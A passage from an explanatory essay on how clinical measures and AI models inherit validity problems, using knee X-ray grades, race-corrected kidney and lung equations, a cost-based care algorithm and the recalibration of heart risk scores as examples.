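Koh and colleagues also cut the model's error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 by replacing just two predicted signs with the radiologists' readings, starting with the most useful sign. Most of the inserted readings came from one radiologist, while at least two had read each knee for the grade, so they saw the result as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone.

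All these figures measure agreement with the grade, so they would be just as good even if the grade missed most of what makes a knee hurt.

### Predicting pain from the same X-rays

Black patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative reported more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays had the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might make the pain worse, which would call for psychological or social help. Or their knees might differ in ways that the grade does not record, which would call for physiotherapy, drugs or surgery. Emma Pierson, one of Koh's co-authors, tried to distinguish between these explanations in a 2021 paper with Jure Leskovec and three other researchers.

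They used the same 36,369 observations. Patients had answered a questionnaire, the Knee Injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score, about pain in each knee during everyday movements. Its pain score runs from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (none). The network received only the X-ray and learned to predict this score, P, by minimising

$$(P - \hat{P})^2 + \lambda \sum_j (C_j - \hat{C}_j)^2$$

where the C_j are the grade and 18 other X-ray features, including the ten that Koh and colleagues kept. This looks like the loss for a joint bottleneck model. The difference is that the prediction of pain did not have to pass through the predicted signs, so the network could use anything in the image.

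Pierson's team then took 1,295 patients whom the network had not trained on and fitted the equation

$$P = a + bS + dG$$

where S is a measure of severity and G records whether the patient is Black. The size of d is the gap in pain that remains between Black and other patients with equally severe arthritis. They repeated this for patients with household incomes below $50,000 and for those without a college degree.

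| Gap in pain score (points) | No adjustment | Adjusted for the grade | Adjusted for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap, and the network's score accounted for 43 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 33 to 56).

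The network learned more than a finer version of the grade. When the team cut its score into five bins of the same sizes as the five grades, the bins matched the radiologists' grades for only 49 per cent of knees and still predicted pain better. The network also did more than reweight the usual signs. The grade and the other 18 features together explained 73 per cent of the variance in its score, but adjusting for them left the score's relation to pain almost unchanged (a slope of 0.95, against 0.94 before).

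The team also simulated a rule under which a knee qualifies for replacement if it is both painful and severely arthritic. Under this rule, 11 per cent of Black patients' knees qualified when severity was defined as grade 3 or above, and 22 per cent when it was defined by the network's score. Both versions classed the same number of knees as severely arthritic, so for each knee that gained the label, another lost it.

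### Why editing the signs would not help

What follows is an inference, because neither team tested a bottleneck model against pain. Let K be the grade and c the ten signs. The second part of Koh and colleagues' model learns the average grade of knees with a given set of signs. If a radiologist replaces every predicted sign with her own reading, the output becomes roughly

$$\hat{y} = E[K \mid c]$$

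Edits therefore move the output towards the grade, and cannot restore information that both the grade and the signs omit.

Two knees can both lack spurs, narrowing and sclerosis even though only one of them hurts. A radiologist who checks all ten signs will score each one zero and give both knees the lowest grade. In the test data for *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023), 710 of 3,668 X-rays with grade 0 were of knees whose pain passed a standard threshold for symptoms. Radiologists' grades also leave about 9.7 points of the racial gap unexplained, so a bottleneck model that reproduced those grades perfectly would too.

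A developer could keep the ten signs but train the model to predict pain instead of the grade. This would correct the target, but the list would still be too short, because the network's score still predicted pain after Pierson's team adjusted for those ten signs and eight more. In a model trained on the grade, leakage is unlikely to supply the missing information, because training rewards extra information only if it helps predict the grade.

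This is construct under-representation, and most of it comes from the radiologists' grades the model was trained on. Koh and colleagues left out a little more information by dropping eight features and merging two grades, but undoing those choices would not recover what the grades had already omitted.

### Whether the grade is at fault

Koh and colleagues suggest that bottleneck models suit medicine because its tasks are often "normatively defined" by standard concepts, such as bone spurs for osteoarthritis. If the disease is defined as a set of signs, a list of those signs is complete, and pain is a separate matter. This is a reasonable defence of the grade as a measure of structural damage, which is what Kellgren and Lawrence set out to record.

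Even as a measure of structure, the grade matches joint damage only moderately well. Kohn and colleagues cite a study by Wright that compared the grade with the cartilage damage surgeons saw inside the joint. The rank correlation was .30 for the usual front-view X-ray and .42 for an X-ray of the bent knee. The grade is still of some use as a guide to symptoms. In Schiphof's study, the odds of knee complaints were about 18 times as high above the highest cut-off as below it.

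The problem arises when people treat a low grade as evidence that the pain comes from somewhere else. Earlier researchers did this when they adjusted for the grade, found that most of the racial gap remained, and looked for causes outside the knee. Kane would point out that this use needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that the grade records bone changes well.

### How much the network adds

For individual patients, the network's advantage is small. Its score explained 16 per cent of the variance in pain, compared with 10 per cent for the grade. Pain scores had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so the typical error in predicting one knee's pain would be about 14.8 points using the network's score and 15.4 using the grade.

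The larger effect on the racial gap is compatible with this. In the equation above, a severity score shrinks the gap by its slope, b, times the difference between the two groups' average scores. Individual errors mostly cancel out in those averages.

However, if a network can recognise from an X-ray that a patient is probably Black, it can predict more pain for Black patients in general. The unexplained gap in pain would then shrink whether or not its cause lay in the knee. Pierson's team found that the score still predicted pain after adjusting for race, income and education, with a slope of 0.83. The score therefore contains more than group membership, but this result doesn't show how much of the 43 per cent comes from recognising groups.

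In a more informative experiment, they trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but mixed groups accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The team attributes the improvement to the diversity of the training data. Diversity is probably part of the reason, but recognising race could also contribute, so a fifth is the safer estimate.

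A network could also use the clinic as a shortcut, because X-rays can contain marks peculiar to the site that took them, and patients at some sites may report more pain than at others. Hill and colleagues cropped their images partly to keep their network from learning such marks. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, warn more generally about shortcuts in predicting patients' outcomes from X-rays. Pierson's team had checked for this problem by training on four of the initiative's five sites and testing on the fifth, repeating the test for each site. The score's advantage over the grade was smaller in this check but still large, with the score accounting for an average of 31 per cent of the racial gap and the grade for 7 per cent.

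Hill and colleagues, working separately at Dartmouth, also predicted pain from the initiative's X-rays. Their network explained 14 per cent of the variance in pain, close to the earlier result. Pierson's network was given both knees and made some use of the other knee, but Hill's was given only one at a time, so the second knee was probably not the main source of information about pain. However, they used patients from the same study and did not analyse the racial gap, so they did not replicate that finding.

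They emphasise that their network caught many painful knees that the grade missed, including 404 of the 710 with grade 0. This is less impressive than it sounds, because at a slightly looser pain threshold, and across all grades, the network flagged 62 per cent of painful knees but also 39 per cent of the others. It did worse at grade 4, the opposite end of the scale, where it identified only 13 of the 88 knees with little pain.

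### A signal without a name

Neither team knows what its network detects. Pierson's team covered parts of an X-ray to see which ones changed the prediction. The area around the joint space mattered most, which gives a location but not a concept. In the 22 per cent of observations that had magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scores, ten yes-or-no summaries of damage to cartilage, meniscus and bone marrow accounted for 2 per cent of the racial gap, while the network's score accounted for 52 per cent.

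Some of the signal could still come from damage that doctors have names for. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference of MRI-defined cartilage and meniscal damage*, used deep learning to infer such damage from ordinary X-rays in the same database. Ten yes-or-no summaries may be too coarse to capture it. When Pierson's team adjusted for the 18 X-ray features, they gave unscored patients the same zeros that Koh and colleagues later used. Part of the supposedly unknown signal may therefore be ordinary sclerosis or cysts in low-grade knees that no radiologist had scored.

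Developers cannot add the signal to a concept bottleneck model in the usual way until someone identifies it, because people need to know what a concept is before they can label examples of it. They could instead add the network's pain prediction as an extra input. A radiologist would then see that this number had raised the predicted severity, but she could not check it against the X-ray or correct it, as she could with the model's reading of a bone spur.

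Pain scores are imperfect too. Hill and colleagues estimate that the smallest change the questionnaire can reliably detect in one person of this age is at least 20 points. Averages over many patients can be far more precise, but they don't remove differences in how groups use the questionnaire. If Black and white patients with equal pain tended to answer differently, measurement invariance would fail, and a network that predicts the answers could learn the difference.

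### From a pain score to surgery

In Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), a university news article, Leskovec said, "The pain is in the knee." He argued that otherwise even AI could not have found it in an X-ray. But an X-ray also contains clues to traits such as body weight, which can be associated with pain for other reasons. When Pierson's team adjusted for age, sex, weight relative to height, smoking, past knee injuries and several other factors, the slope fell from 0.94 to 0.77. Most of the signal remained, which supports Leskovec, though adjusting for known factors cannot rule out unknown ones.

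Whether more Black patients should have surgery is a separate question. The team calls its analysis of access to surgery speculative because it did not observe how surgeons decide or whether patients with high network scores benefit from an operation. It also notes that no trial has specifically shown that the benefit of knee replacement depends on how the X-ray looks. The team's cut-off for "severe pain" was 86.1 out of 100. Hill and colleagues use that score as the threshold for having any symptoms and reserve "severe" for scores below 50. The rise from 11 to 22 per cent therefore shows how much a rule can depend on its measure of severity, but it is a poor estimate of how many people need knee replacements.

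Researchers still train models on the grade. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures narrowing, spurs and sclerosis separately, then combines them with the image to predict a grade. Agreement with the radiologists' grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.63 from the measurements alone and 0.84 with the image added. When the researchers removed the narrowing measurements, the full system recognised none of the grade-4 knees, down from 88 per cent.

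Irfan and colleagues argue that this match with the grade's logic lets a non-specialist trust or challenge the result. The match is good evidence that the system uses narrowing to identify severe cases. They also warn that surgeons typically require grade 3 or above, so a patient could lose a referral if a model misreads a 3 as a 2. A patient whose painful knee is correctly graded 2 could also lose the referral, but this would not show up as an error in any comparison with the radiologists' grades.

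## Group corrections and proxy outcomes in risk scores

The knee grade's main fault is that it leaves things out. Clinical risk scores have two other common faults, which were present in hospitals long before anyone fed the scores to an AI system. Some scores contain a group correction, which applies an average difference between two groups to every member as if it were a fact about that person. Others predict a proxy, an outcome that is easy to record, instead of the outcome people care about. Kidney and lung tests have used group corrections, and an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care predicted a proxy.

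### Estimating how well kidneys filter

The standard measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly requires injecting a marker substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories instead measure creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when filtration slows, and convert it into an estimated rate, the eGFR. Healthy young adults have an eGFR of around 100. An eGFR that stays below 60 for three months usually leads to a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, and at 20 or below an American patient can start to build up waiting time for a transplant.

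Creatinine comes from muscle, so a muscular person has more of it than a slight person with equally good kidneys. Messick would call this construct-irrelevant variance. The equations try to remove it by adjusting for age and sex, and for two decades they also adjusted for race. In 2009 a research group called CKD-EPI published this version:

$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \min(S/\kappa,1)^{\alpha} \times \max(S/\kappa,1)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.018\,[\text{if female}] \times 1.159\,[\text{if Black}]$$

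S is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, from the US kidney disease institute (NIDDK), gives the same race coefficient, 1.159, which raises a Black patient's estimate by 15.9 per cent.

The number came from a regression. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* recounts that CKD-EPI pooled ten studies that had measured filtration directly and looked for variables that helped predict it. At the same creatinine, age and sex, Black participants had higher filtration on average. The developers of an earlier equation, from 1999, had attributed this to greater average muscle mass. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls that idea a misconception without evidence behind it.

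There was still a serious argument for the coefficient. If Black patients have more creatinine at the same level of filtration, an equation that ignores this will make their kidneys look worse than they are, and measurement invariance will fail. But a coefficient can only correct the average, so a thin Black man with little muscle got the same 15.9 per cent increase as a Black weightlifter. The correction was also inaccurate on average. When Lesley Inker and colleagues compared the 2009 equation with measured filtration in new data, it overestimated filtration by a median of 3.7 points in Black participants and 0.5 in others, according to HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race* (2021).

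### One blood test on either side of 20

Inker's group published a replacement in 2021. They kept the form of the 2009 equation but removed the race term and refitted the other numbers. *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* gives both equations, so we can apply each to the same patient, a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.69, about four times a typical level.

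| Equation | If he is Black | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| 2021 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Under the 2009 equation, whether this man could start building up waiting time depended only on his recorded race. If he was recorded as Black, his estimate without the coefficient had to fall to 17.3 before he could start, because multiplying 17.3 by the coefficient of 1.159 gives the qualifying value of 20. Obayemi and colleagues cite a modelled median delay of 1.9 years for such patients.

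The 2021 figure lies between the two older ones because an equation fitted to both groups without race gives estimates between those for each group. It therefore raises estimates for everyone who is not Black. A 50-year-old white man whose estimate was 19 under the 2009 equation gets 20.2 under the 2021 equation and no longer meets the limit.

In July 2022 the network that runs the American transplant system banned hospitals from using race-based estimates of kidney function to assess candidates. From January 2023 it gave hospitals a year to find Black candidates who would have qualified sooner under a race-free estimate and to backdate their waiting time. Obayemi and colleagues studied this process at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where the national registry had identified 274 candidates for backdating. Of these, 109 gained waiting time, an average of 2.7 years (median 1.7), and 27 of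 them had received a kidney by July 2024. Another 104 gained none because the hospital could not find an old blood test showing that they would have qualified earlier. The rest had died, left the list or already had a transplant. Two other hospitals restored time for 26 and 54 per cent of their candidates.

### Who moved, and whether they should have

A change of a few points matters most to the many people near a threshold. In *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*, Oliver, Nee and colleagues (2024) applied both equations to 1.5 million adults in the US military's health system. The median estimate fell by 8 points for Black adults and rose by 4 for everyone else. The number of Black adults with an eGFR persistently below 60 grew by 58 per cent, from 4,147 to 6,556, and the number of other adults fell by 30 per cent, from 27,596 to 19,213. There were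 47 more Black adults and 204 fewer others below 20, the transplant limit.

In Europe, where few patients had the coefficient applied, the new equation mostly removes diagnoses. Preda, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *When equations disagree*, recalculated the results of 60,323 patients at a Romanian hospital and found that up to 29 per cent no longer met the criteria for kidney disease. Their breakdown by stage suggests that this figure describes men over 65 in the mildest qualifying stage. Of all the men over 65 with an estimate below 60, about 9 per cent moved above that threshold. They also point out that the old and new equations ranked patients almost identically, so two scores can correlate highly and still put some patients on different sides of a cut-off.

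In a study of 21,617 Amsterdam residents, switching to a kidney function equation without race raised the number of people with an eGFR below 60 from 56 to 97 among African Surinamese participants and from 32 to 67 among Ghanaians. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation* (Huisman, Vosters and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless concluded that the equations are clinically interchangeable, as the total number of people with kidney disease barely changed, from 2,335 to 2,351. But the study's definition of kidney disease also counted anyone with enough albumin, a protein, in the urine, and most cases qualified that way whichever equation the researchers used. The conclusion is therefore fair for the totals but not for these two groups.

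None of these three studies measured filtration directly, so they show which patients were reclassified but not whether the new classifications were correct. The review *CYSTATIN C* states that the 2021 equation slightly underestimates filtration in Black people and overestimates it in others, and that the 2009 equation is more accurate for people who are not Black. Invariance therefore still fails, but in the opposite direction. How much this matters depends on the decision. An estimate that is too low can get a patient onto the transplant list early, but it can also rule someone out as a kidney donor or limit their dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

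A better indicator would help more than another adjustment to the formula. Cystatin C is a blood protein that reflects filtration and, according to the same review, does not depend on race. *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR* (2021), which introduced the new equations, found that combining it with creatinine and leaving race out gave more accurate estimates and smaller differences between the groups than using either substance alone.

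### What a model takes over from a kidney estimate

Suppose a hospital trained a model in 2019 to predict kidney failure, using eGFR as an input. When its laboratory switches to the corrected equation, the inputs drop by about 8 points for Black patients and rise by about 4 for others, even though no one's kidneys have changed. The model will then predict a higher risk for Black patients, as if their kidney function had declined. Correcting the human measure has therefore introduced a new error. If the hospital kept the creatinine results, engineers can easily fix this by recalculating the old estimates and retraining the model.

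Labels can be harder to correct. If the model learned to predict when a patient's eGFR would reach 20, recalculating eGFR without the race coefficient corrects the labels. But if it learned to predict when patients joined the transplant list, the coefficient has already affected those dates, and no formula can recover when a doctor would otherwise have referred someone. The evidence can also disappear quickly, as it did for the 104 Northwestern candidates without an old blood test. Removing race from the model's inputs would not solve this, because other details in a medical record can partly reveal a patient's race.

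The fault is hardest to see in an explanation. "Not eligible, because kidney function is above 20" would have faithfully described how a model treated the man in the table. A doctor who checked it against the laboratory report would have found a value of 20.9 and agreed.

Sometimes a model inherits very little. Huisman and colleagues also fed both estimates into a heart-risk equation, and the predicted risks were almost identical.

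### Whose lungs count as normal

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out in one second (FEV1) and in one full breath (FVC). Litres mean little on their own, because tall people have bigger lungs than short people and lungs weaken with age. Doctors therefore use a reference equation, which gives the average for healthy people of the same age, height and sex, and how much they vary. The patient's result becomes

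$$z = \frac{\text{measured} - \text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

and doctors call it abnormal below −1.64. By construction, 5 per cent of the healthy reference group fall below that line. The equation is therefore a definition of "normal", and the definition depends on whom the researchers chose as the reference group.

The Global Lung Function Initiative's standard 2012 equations had separate versions for several racial groups, and the version for Black patients predicted smaller lung volumes. Suppose a woman exhales 2.4 litres in one second. If the version for her group predicts 2.8 litres, with a standard deviation of 0.4, her z-score is −1.0, which is in the normal range. If another version predicts 3.1 litres with the same standard deviation, her z-score is −1.75, which is below the normal range. Ancestry accounts for some of the difference between groups, but so do exposures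 such as air pollution, which means an equation built from people who breathed polluted air includes some of that damage in what it defines as normal.

In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single equation for everyone, which doctors call "race-neutral". Boas, Tan and Ren (2025), in *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024*, explain that it is a weighted average of the race-specific equations, and that "neutral" only means that users don't have to enter a patient's race. Different weights would move the line between normal and abnormal.

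In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied both the race-specific and the race-neutral equations to old tests at a Boston hospital. Under the race-neutral equations, 19.2 per cent of 988 Black patients went from normal to abnormal on at least one of the two measures, and 15.0 per cent of 22,297 white patients went from abnormal to normal on at least one. The researchers checked whether these changes were right by looking at how the patients' lung function changed afterwards. Black patients whose FEV1 was reclassified as abnormal lost 2.06 per cent of it a year, which is closer to the loss among Black patients who were abnormal under both sets of equations (1.89) than among those who were normal under both (1.59). White patients whose FEV1 was reclassified as normal lost 1.82 per cent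 a year, much like white patients who were normal under both (1.97).

Vyas and colleagues conclude that the new categories are accurate, a stronger conclusion than their data support. None of the differences was statistically significant. Only 110 Black patients had their FEV1 reclassified, and the confidence interval for their yearly loss is 0.64 to 3.47 per cent. The FVC results did not fit the pattern, since Black patients who were reclassified as abnormal on that measure declined no faster than those who stayed normal.

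The largest shifts come from a hospital where most patients are Black. Russell, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, reanalysed 7,877 patients' tests at Grady Memorial in Atlanta. With these equations, the share with an abnormal FEV1 rose from 37.4 to 52.1 per cent among Black patients and fell from 48.0 to 38.0 per cent among white patients. The change was far larger for total lung capacity, where abnormal results among Black patients rose from 6.7 to 40.8 per cent. Grady had been lowering the expected capacity for Black patients by 12 per cent, and its reference values for men dated from 1964. The recommended replacement values for lung capacity come only from white populations, so one report can now compare a Black patient's FEV1 with an average of several groups and the same patient's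 lung capacity with that of white people.

Boas and colleagues infer from such shifts that doctors have probably underestimated lung disease in Black patients. Russell and colleagues caution that their own figures do not necessarily mean better detection. They also cite studies in which the averaged equation predicted breathlessness, walking distance and death at least as well as the race-specific ones. Those findings are a good reason to stop asking for a patient's race, but they do not show where the cut-off should be. Erring on the side of more diagnoses is not automatically safe, because an "abnormal" result can bring a patient specialist care but can also lead to them losing a job or being refused an operation.

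A model trained on reports written before 2023 to recognise "abnormal lung function" on chest X-rays would have learned a lower standard for Black patients. Engineers could relabel the data from the recorded litres, but they would have to choose a definition of normal, and nobody has shown that the averaged definition is correct. A model that takes z-scores as input would receive different values for the same breath depending on the patient's recorded race. An explanation that mentions "normal lung function" is incomplete unless it specifies the group used to define normal.

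A model that predicts a later event, such as a hospital admission, could use lung volume in litres, height, age and sex directly, without a definition of "normal". Its usefulness would then depend on whether the recorded event was the one its developers meant to predict.

### Predicting cost in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are scarce, so many systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Patients with scores in the top 3 per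 cent qualified for the programme automatically.

At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse-controlled diabetes than white patients with the same score. Yet the software did what its makers had trained it to do. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Write R for the score, C for cost and H for illness, and let E stand for an average:

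$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{White}] \quad \text{but} \quad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

The score was well calibrated for cost in both groups, so a developer who checked it against cost would have found almost nothing wrong. The racial gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and work, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from using cost as the label, and a more accurate model of cost would have reproduced it.

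To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

| Model predicts | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
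| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. A larger change often quoted from the same paper, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation, and no model the researchers trained achieved it. In the simulation, they took the original software's top group and kept replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off until those at the margin were equally ill.

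The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. An index that combined predicted health with predicted cost then reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. The count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure, because patients must see a doctor to be diagnosed, and the obstacles that reduce spending could also reduce diagnoses. It is also an assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme.

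Doctors were supposed to act as a check. The software showed them the records of each patient in the top 45 per cent and prompted them to decide whether to enrol the patient. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference well within chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 per cent. The doctors' review corrected very little of the bias, even though they could see much more than the score.

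When no better label exists, developers can still choose their inputs with care. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that adding inputs can make a model better at predicting the proxy but worse at predicting the real outcome. Their main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes neighbourhood will predict arrests better but wrongly rank that person as the higher risk for crime. For an input with a linear effect, their rule is to exclude it if, after adjusting for the other inputs, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

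Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one using only current health and the other adding past spending, age, sex and race. At every programme size, the model using only current health identified more of the patients who would have three or more chronic conditions the following year, and it selected more Black patients. But to apply the rule, developers need some idea of how each input relates to the true outcome, which they lack when they settle for a proxy. The researchers suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, or simulating it under a range of assumptions.

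Other software can inherit the problem even if it uses no cost data. If a scheduling system takes the risk score as an input and puts high scorers first, Black patients will wait longer than equally ill white patients, and nothing in the scheduling system's own code will show why. An explanation of the score would not reveal the reason either. It might accurately list the diagnoses and last year's hospital bills that led the software to predict high or low spending for a patient. The error is in the word "risk", which a doctor will take to mean risk to the patient's health. Labelling the number "expected spending next year" would not have changed who scored highest, but doctors would have known that the score predicted spending.

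## What recalibrating a score can and cannot repair

Developers can repair a faulty score in three ways. They can rescale the output, so that a patient whose predicted risk was 10 per cent now gets 7. They can change the inputs, as kidney researchers did when they dropped race and, in a better version, added cystatin C. Or they can change the target, as Obermeyer's team did when they trained a model to predict illness instead of cost. Rescaling, which statisticians call recalibration, is the easiest because it needs only the old scores and a record of what happened to the people who received them. Cardiologists have tried all three repairs on scores that predict heart attacks and strokes.

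### New numbers in the same order

A score is well calibrated if its predictions match the rates at which events happen. Among people whose predicted risk is 10 per cent, about 10 per cent should have a heart attack or stroke. Discrimination is how well the score ranks people who will have the event above people who won't. A forecast that gives everyone in a town the town's average risk is perfectly calibrated on average but has no discrimination. Dividing all of a score's predictions by ten destroys its calibration but doesn't change its discrimination, because the ranking stays the same.

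Logistic recalibration works on the logarithm of the odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). If p is the old prediction and p′ the new one, then

$$\text{logit}(p') = a + b\,\text{logit}(p)$$

where a moves all the predictions up or down and b spreads them out or draws them together. Analysts estimate both numbers from a sample of people whose outcomes they know.

Suppose a risk score developed in one country overestimates risk in another, mostly for high-risk patients, and recalibration gives an intercept of a = −1.2 and a slope of b = 0.6. A prediction of 20 per cent has a logit of −1.386. The new logit is −1.2 + 0.6 × (−1.386) = −2.032, which converts back to a risk of 11.6 per cent.

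| Old prediction | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prediction | 4.9% | 7.5% | 11.6% | 19.1% |

The patients stay in the same order, and they would do so for any b above zero. For two patients,

$$\text{logit}(p'_1) - \text{logit}(p'_2) = b\,[\text{logit}(p_1) - \text{logit}(p_2)]$$

Subtracting one person's recalibrated score from another's cancels a, and multiplying by a positive b cannot change the sign of the difference. Whoever had the higher predicted risk before recalibration still has it afterward, so any measure of discrimination that depends only on order stays the same.

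Recalibration therefore cannot repair several of the faults described in earlier sections. Two knees with the same grade will have the same score after rescaling, even if only one of them hurts. The hospital software that predicted cost was already well calibrated for cost, so fitting it to cost again would have changed almost nothing. Fitting it to illness would have given more accurate numbers, but Black patients would still have ranked below equally ill white patients. Developers could change that order by estimating a and b separately for each group, but this would be another group correction, with the same weakness for individuals as the race coefficient in the kidney equation.

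Recalibration also does not affect a programme that takes the thousand highest scorers. It matters when people act once the predicted risk reaches a fixed threshold, such as 7.5 per cent.

### Three heart scores in one Chinese cohort

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, applied three scores to 79,497 people from the Kailuan community in China. The Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) are an American score from 2013, China-PAR is a Chinese score from 2016, and PREVENT is the American Heart Association's 2023 replacement for the PCE. The participants were aged 40 to 79 when the study began in 2006 and 2007, and four fifths were men. Over the next ten years, 4,425 of them had a heart attack or an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery).

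The study's main result for men, that the Pooled Cohort Equations "overestimated" risk by 34.9 per cent, is easy to misread. It comes from a calibration ratio of 0.651, which the methods section defines as predicted events divided by observed events. By that definition, the equations would have underestimated risk. The result makes sense only if the ratio is observed events divided by predicted events, so that events were 34.9 per cent below the prediction and the prediction was about 54 per cent too high. The other figures are consistent with this reading. About 6.2 per cent of the men had an event, which at this ratio implies an average prediction of roughly 9.6 per cent. That average is plausible because the median prediction was 6.8 per cent, with a long tail of higher values.

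On this reading, China-PAR predicted nearly twice as many events among women as occurred. PREVENT, the American score, was close for women but too low for men, who had 29 per cent more events than it predicted.

Li and colleagues then recalibrated each score on a random 60 per cent of the cohort and tested it on the rest. For the two older scores, their first method reset the average level of risk, and their second also adjusted the spread. These scores come from survival models, so the straight-line adjustment applies to ln(−ln(1 − p)) instead of the logit. The argument about order is the same. The table gives the results for men under the Pooled Cohort Equations.

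| | Level only | Level and spread |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | 0.655 | 1.005 |
| Average gap between predicted and observed risk | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Ranking index (guessing: 0.5) | 0.677 | 0.677 |

A slope of 0.655 means that the predictions exaggerated the differences between high-risk and low-risk men. The second method corrected this almost perfectly, but it did not change the ranking index, which is roughly the share of pairs in which the man who had an event first also had the higher score. Li and colleagues fitted men and women separately, so recalibration is certain to preserve the order of scores only within each sex.

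At the thresholds doctors use for prescribing statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, recalibrating the Pooled Cohort Equations would still have led to better decisions for men, and recalibrating China-PAR to better decisions for women. Adding a marker of inflammation and one of insulin resistance did not significantly raise the ranking index for any of the three scores.

A score recalibrated for one population may not be accurate in another. Li and colleagues cite a study from Yinzhou, in south-eastern China, where China-PAR underestimated risk by 20 per cent in men and 40 per cent in women, the opposite of its error in Kailuan. In another study, in rural northern China, the Pooled Cohort Equations underestimated risk by more than 75 per cent, and recalibration did not help. The Kailuan test used a random part of the same cohort, so it is good evidence only for that community in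 those years.

Recalibration also fits a score to the recorded events as if the records were correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some events, and they did not count strokes caused by bleeding, which American tests of these scores usually include. If a fifth of all events are missing from the records, a score fitted to them will be about a fifth too low but will look accurate in every check against the same records.

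One of PREVENT's inputs is an estimate of kidney function, which Li and colleagues calculated with the 2009 equation instead of its race-free replacement. If PREVENT's developers used the newer equation, the Kailuan participants' predicted risk was slightly too high. Recalibration would hide this error by lowering a, and the recalibrated score would then be too low once a laboratory switched to the newer equation. The effect is probably tiny, as it was in Huisman's study, but checking the recalibrated score's calibration would not reveal it.

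### A new equation and lower thresholds

*Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* reports that the Pooled Cohort Equations were overestimating ten-year risk in Americans by 40 to 80 per cent by the time PREVENT appeared. PREVENT's developers fitted a new model to data from more than three million recent patients. They removed race, added kidney function, and offered optional inputs such as a deprivation index based on the patient's zip code.

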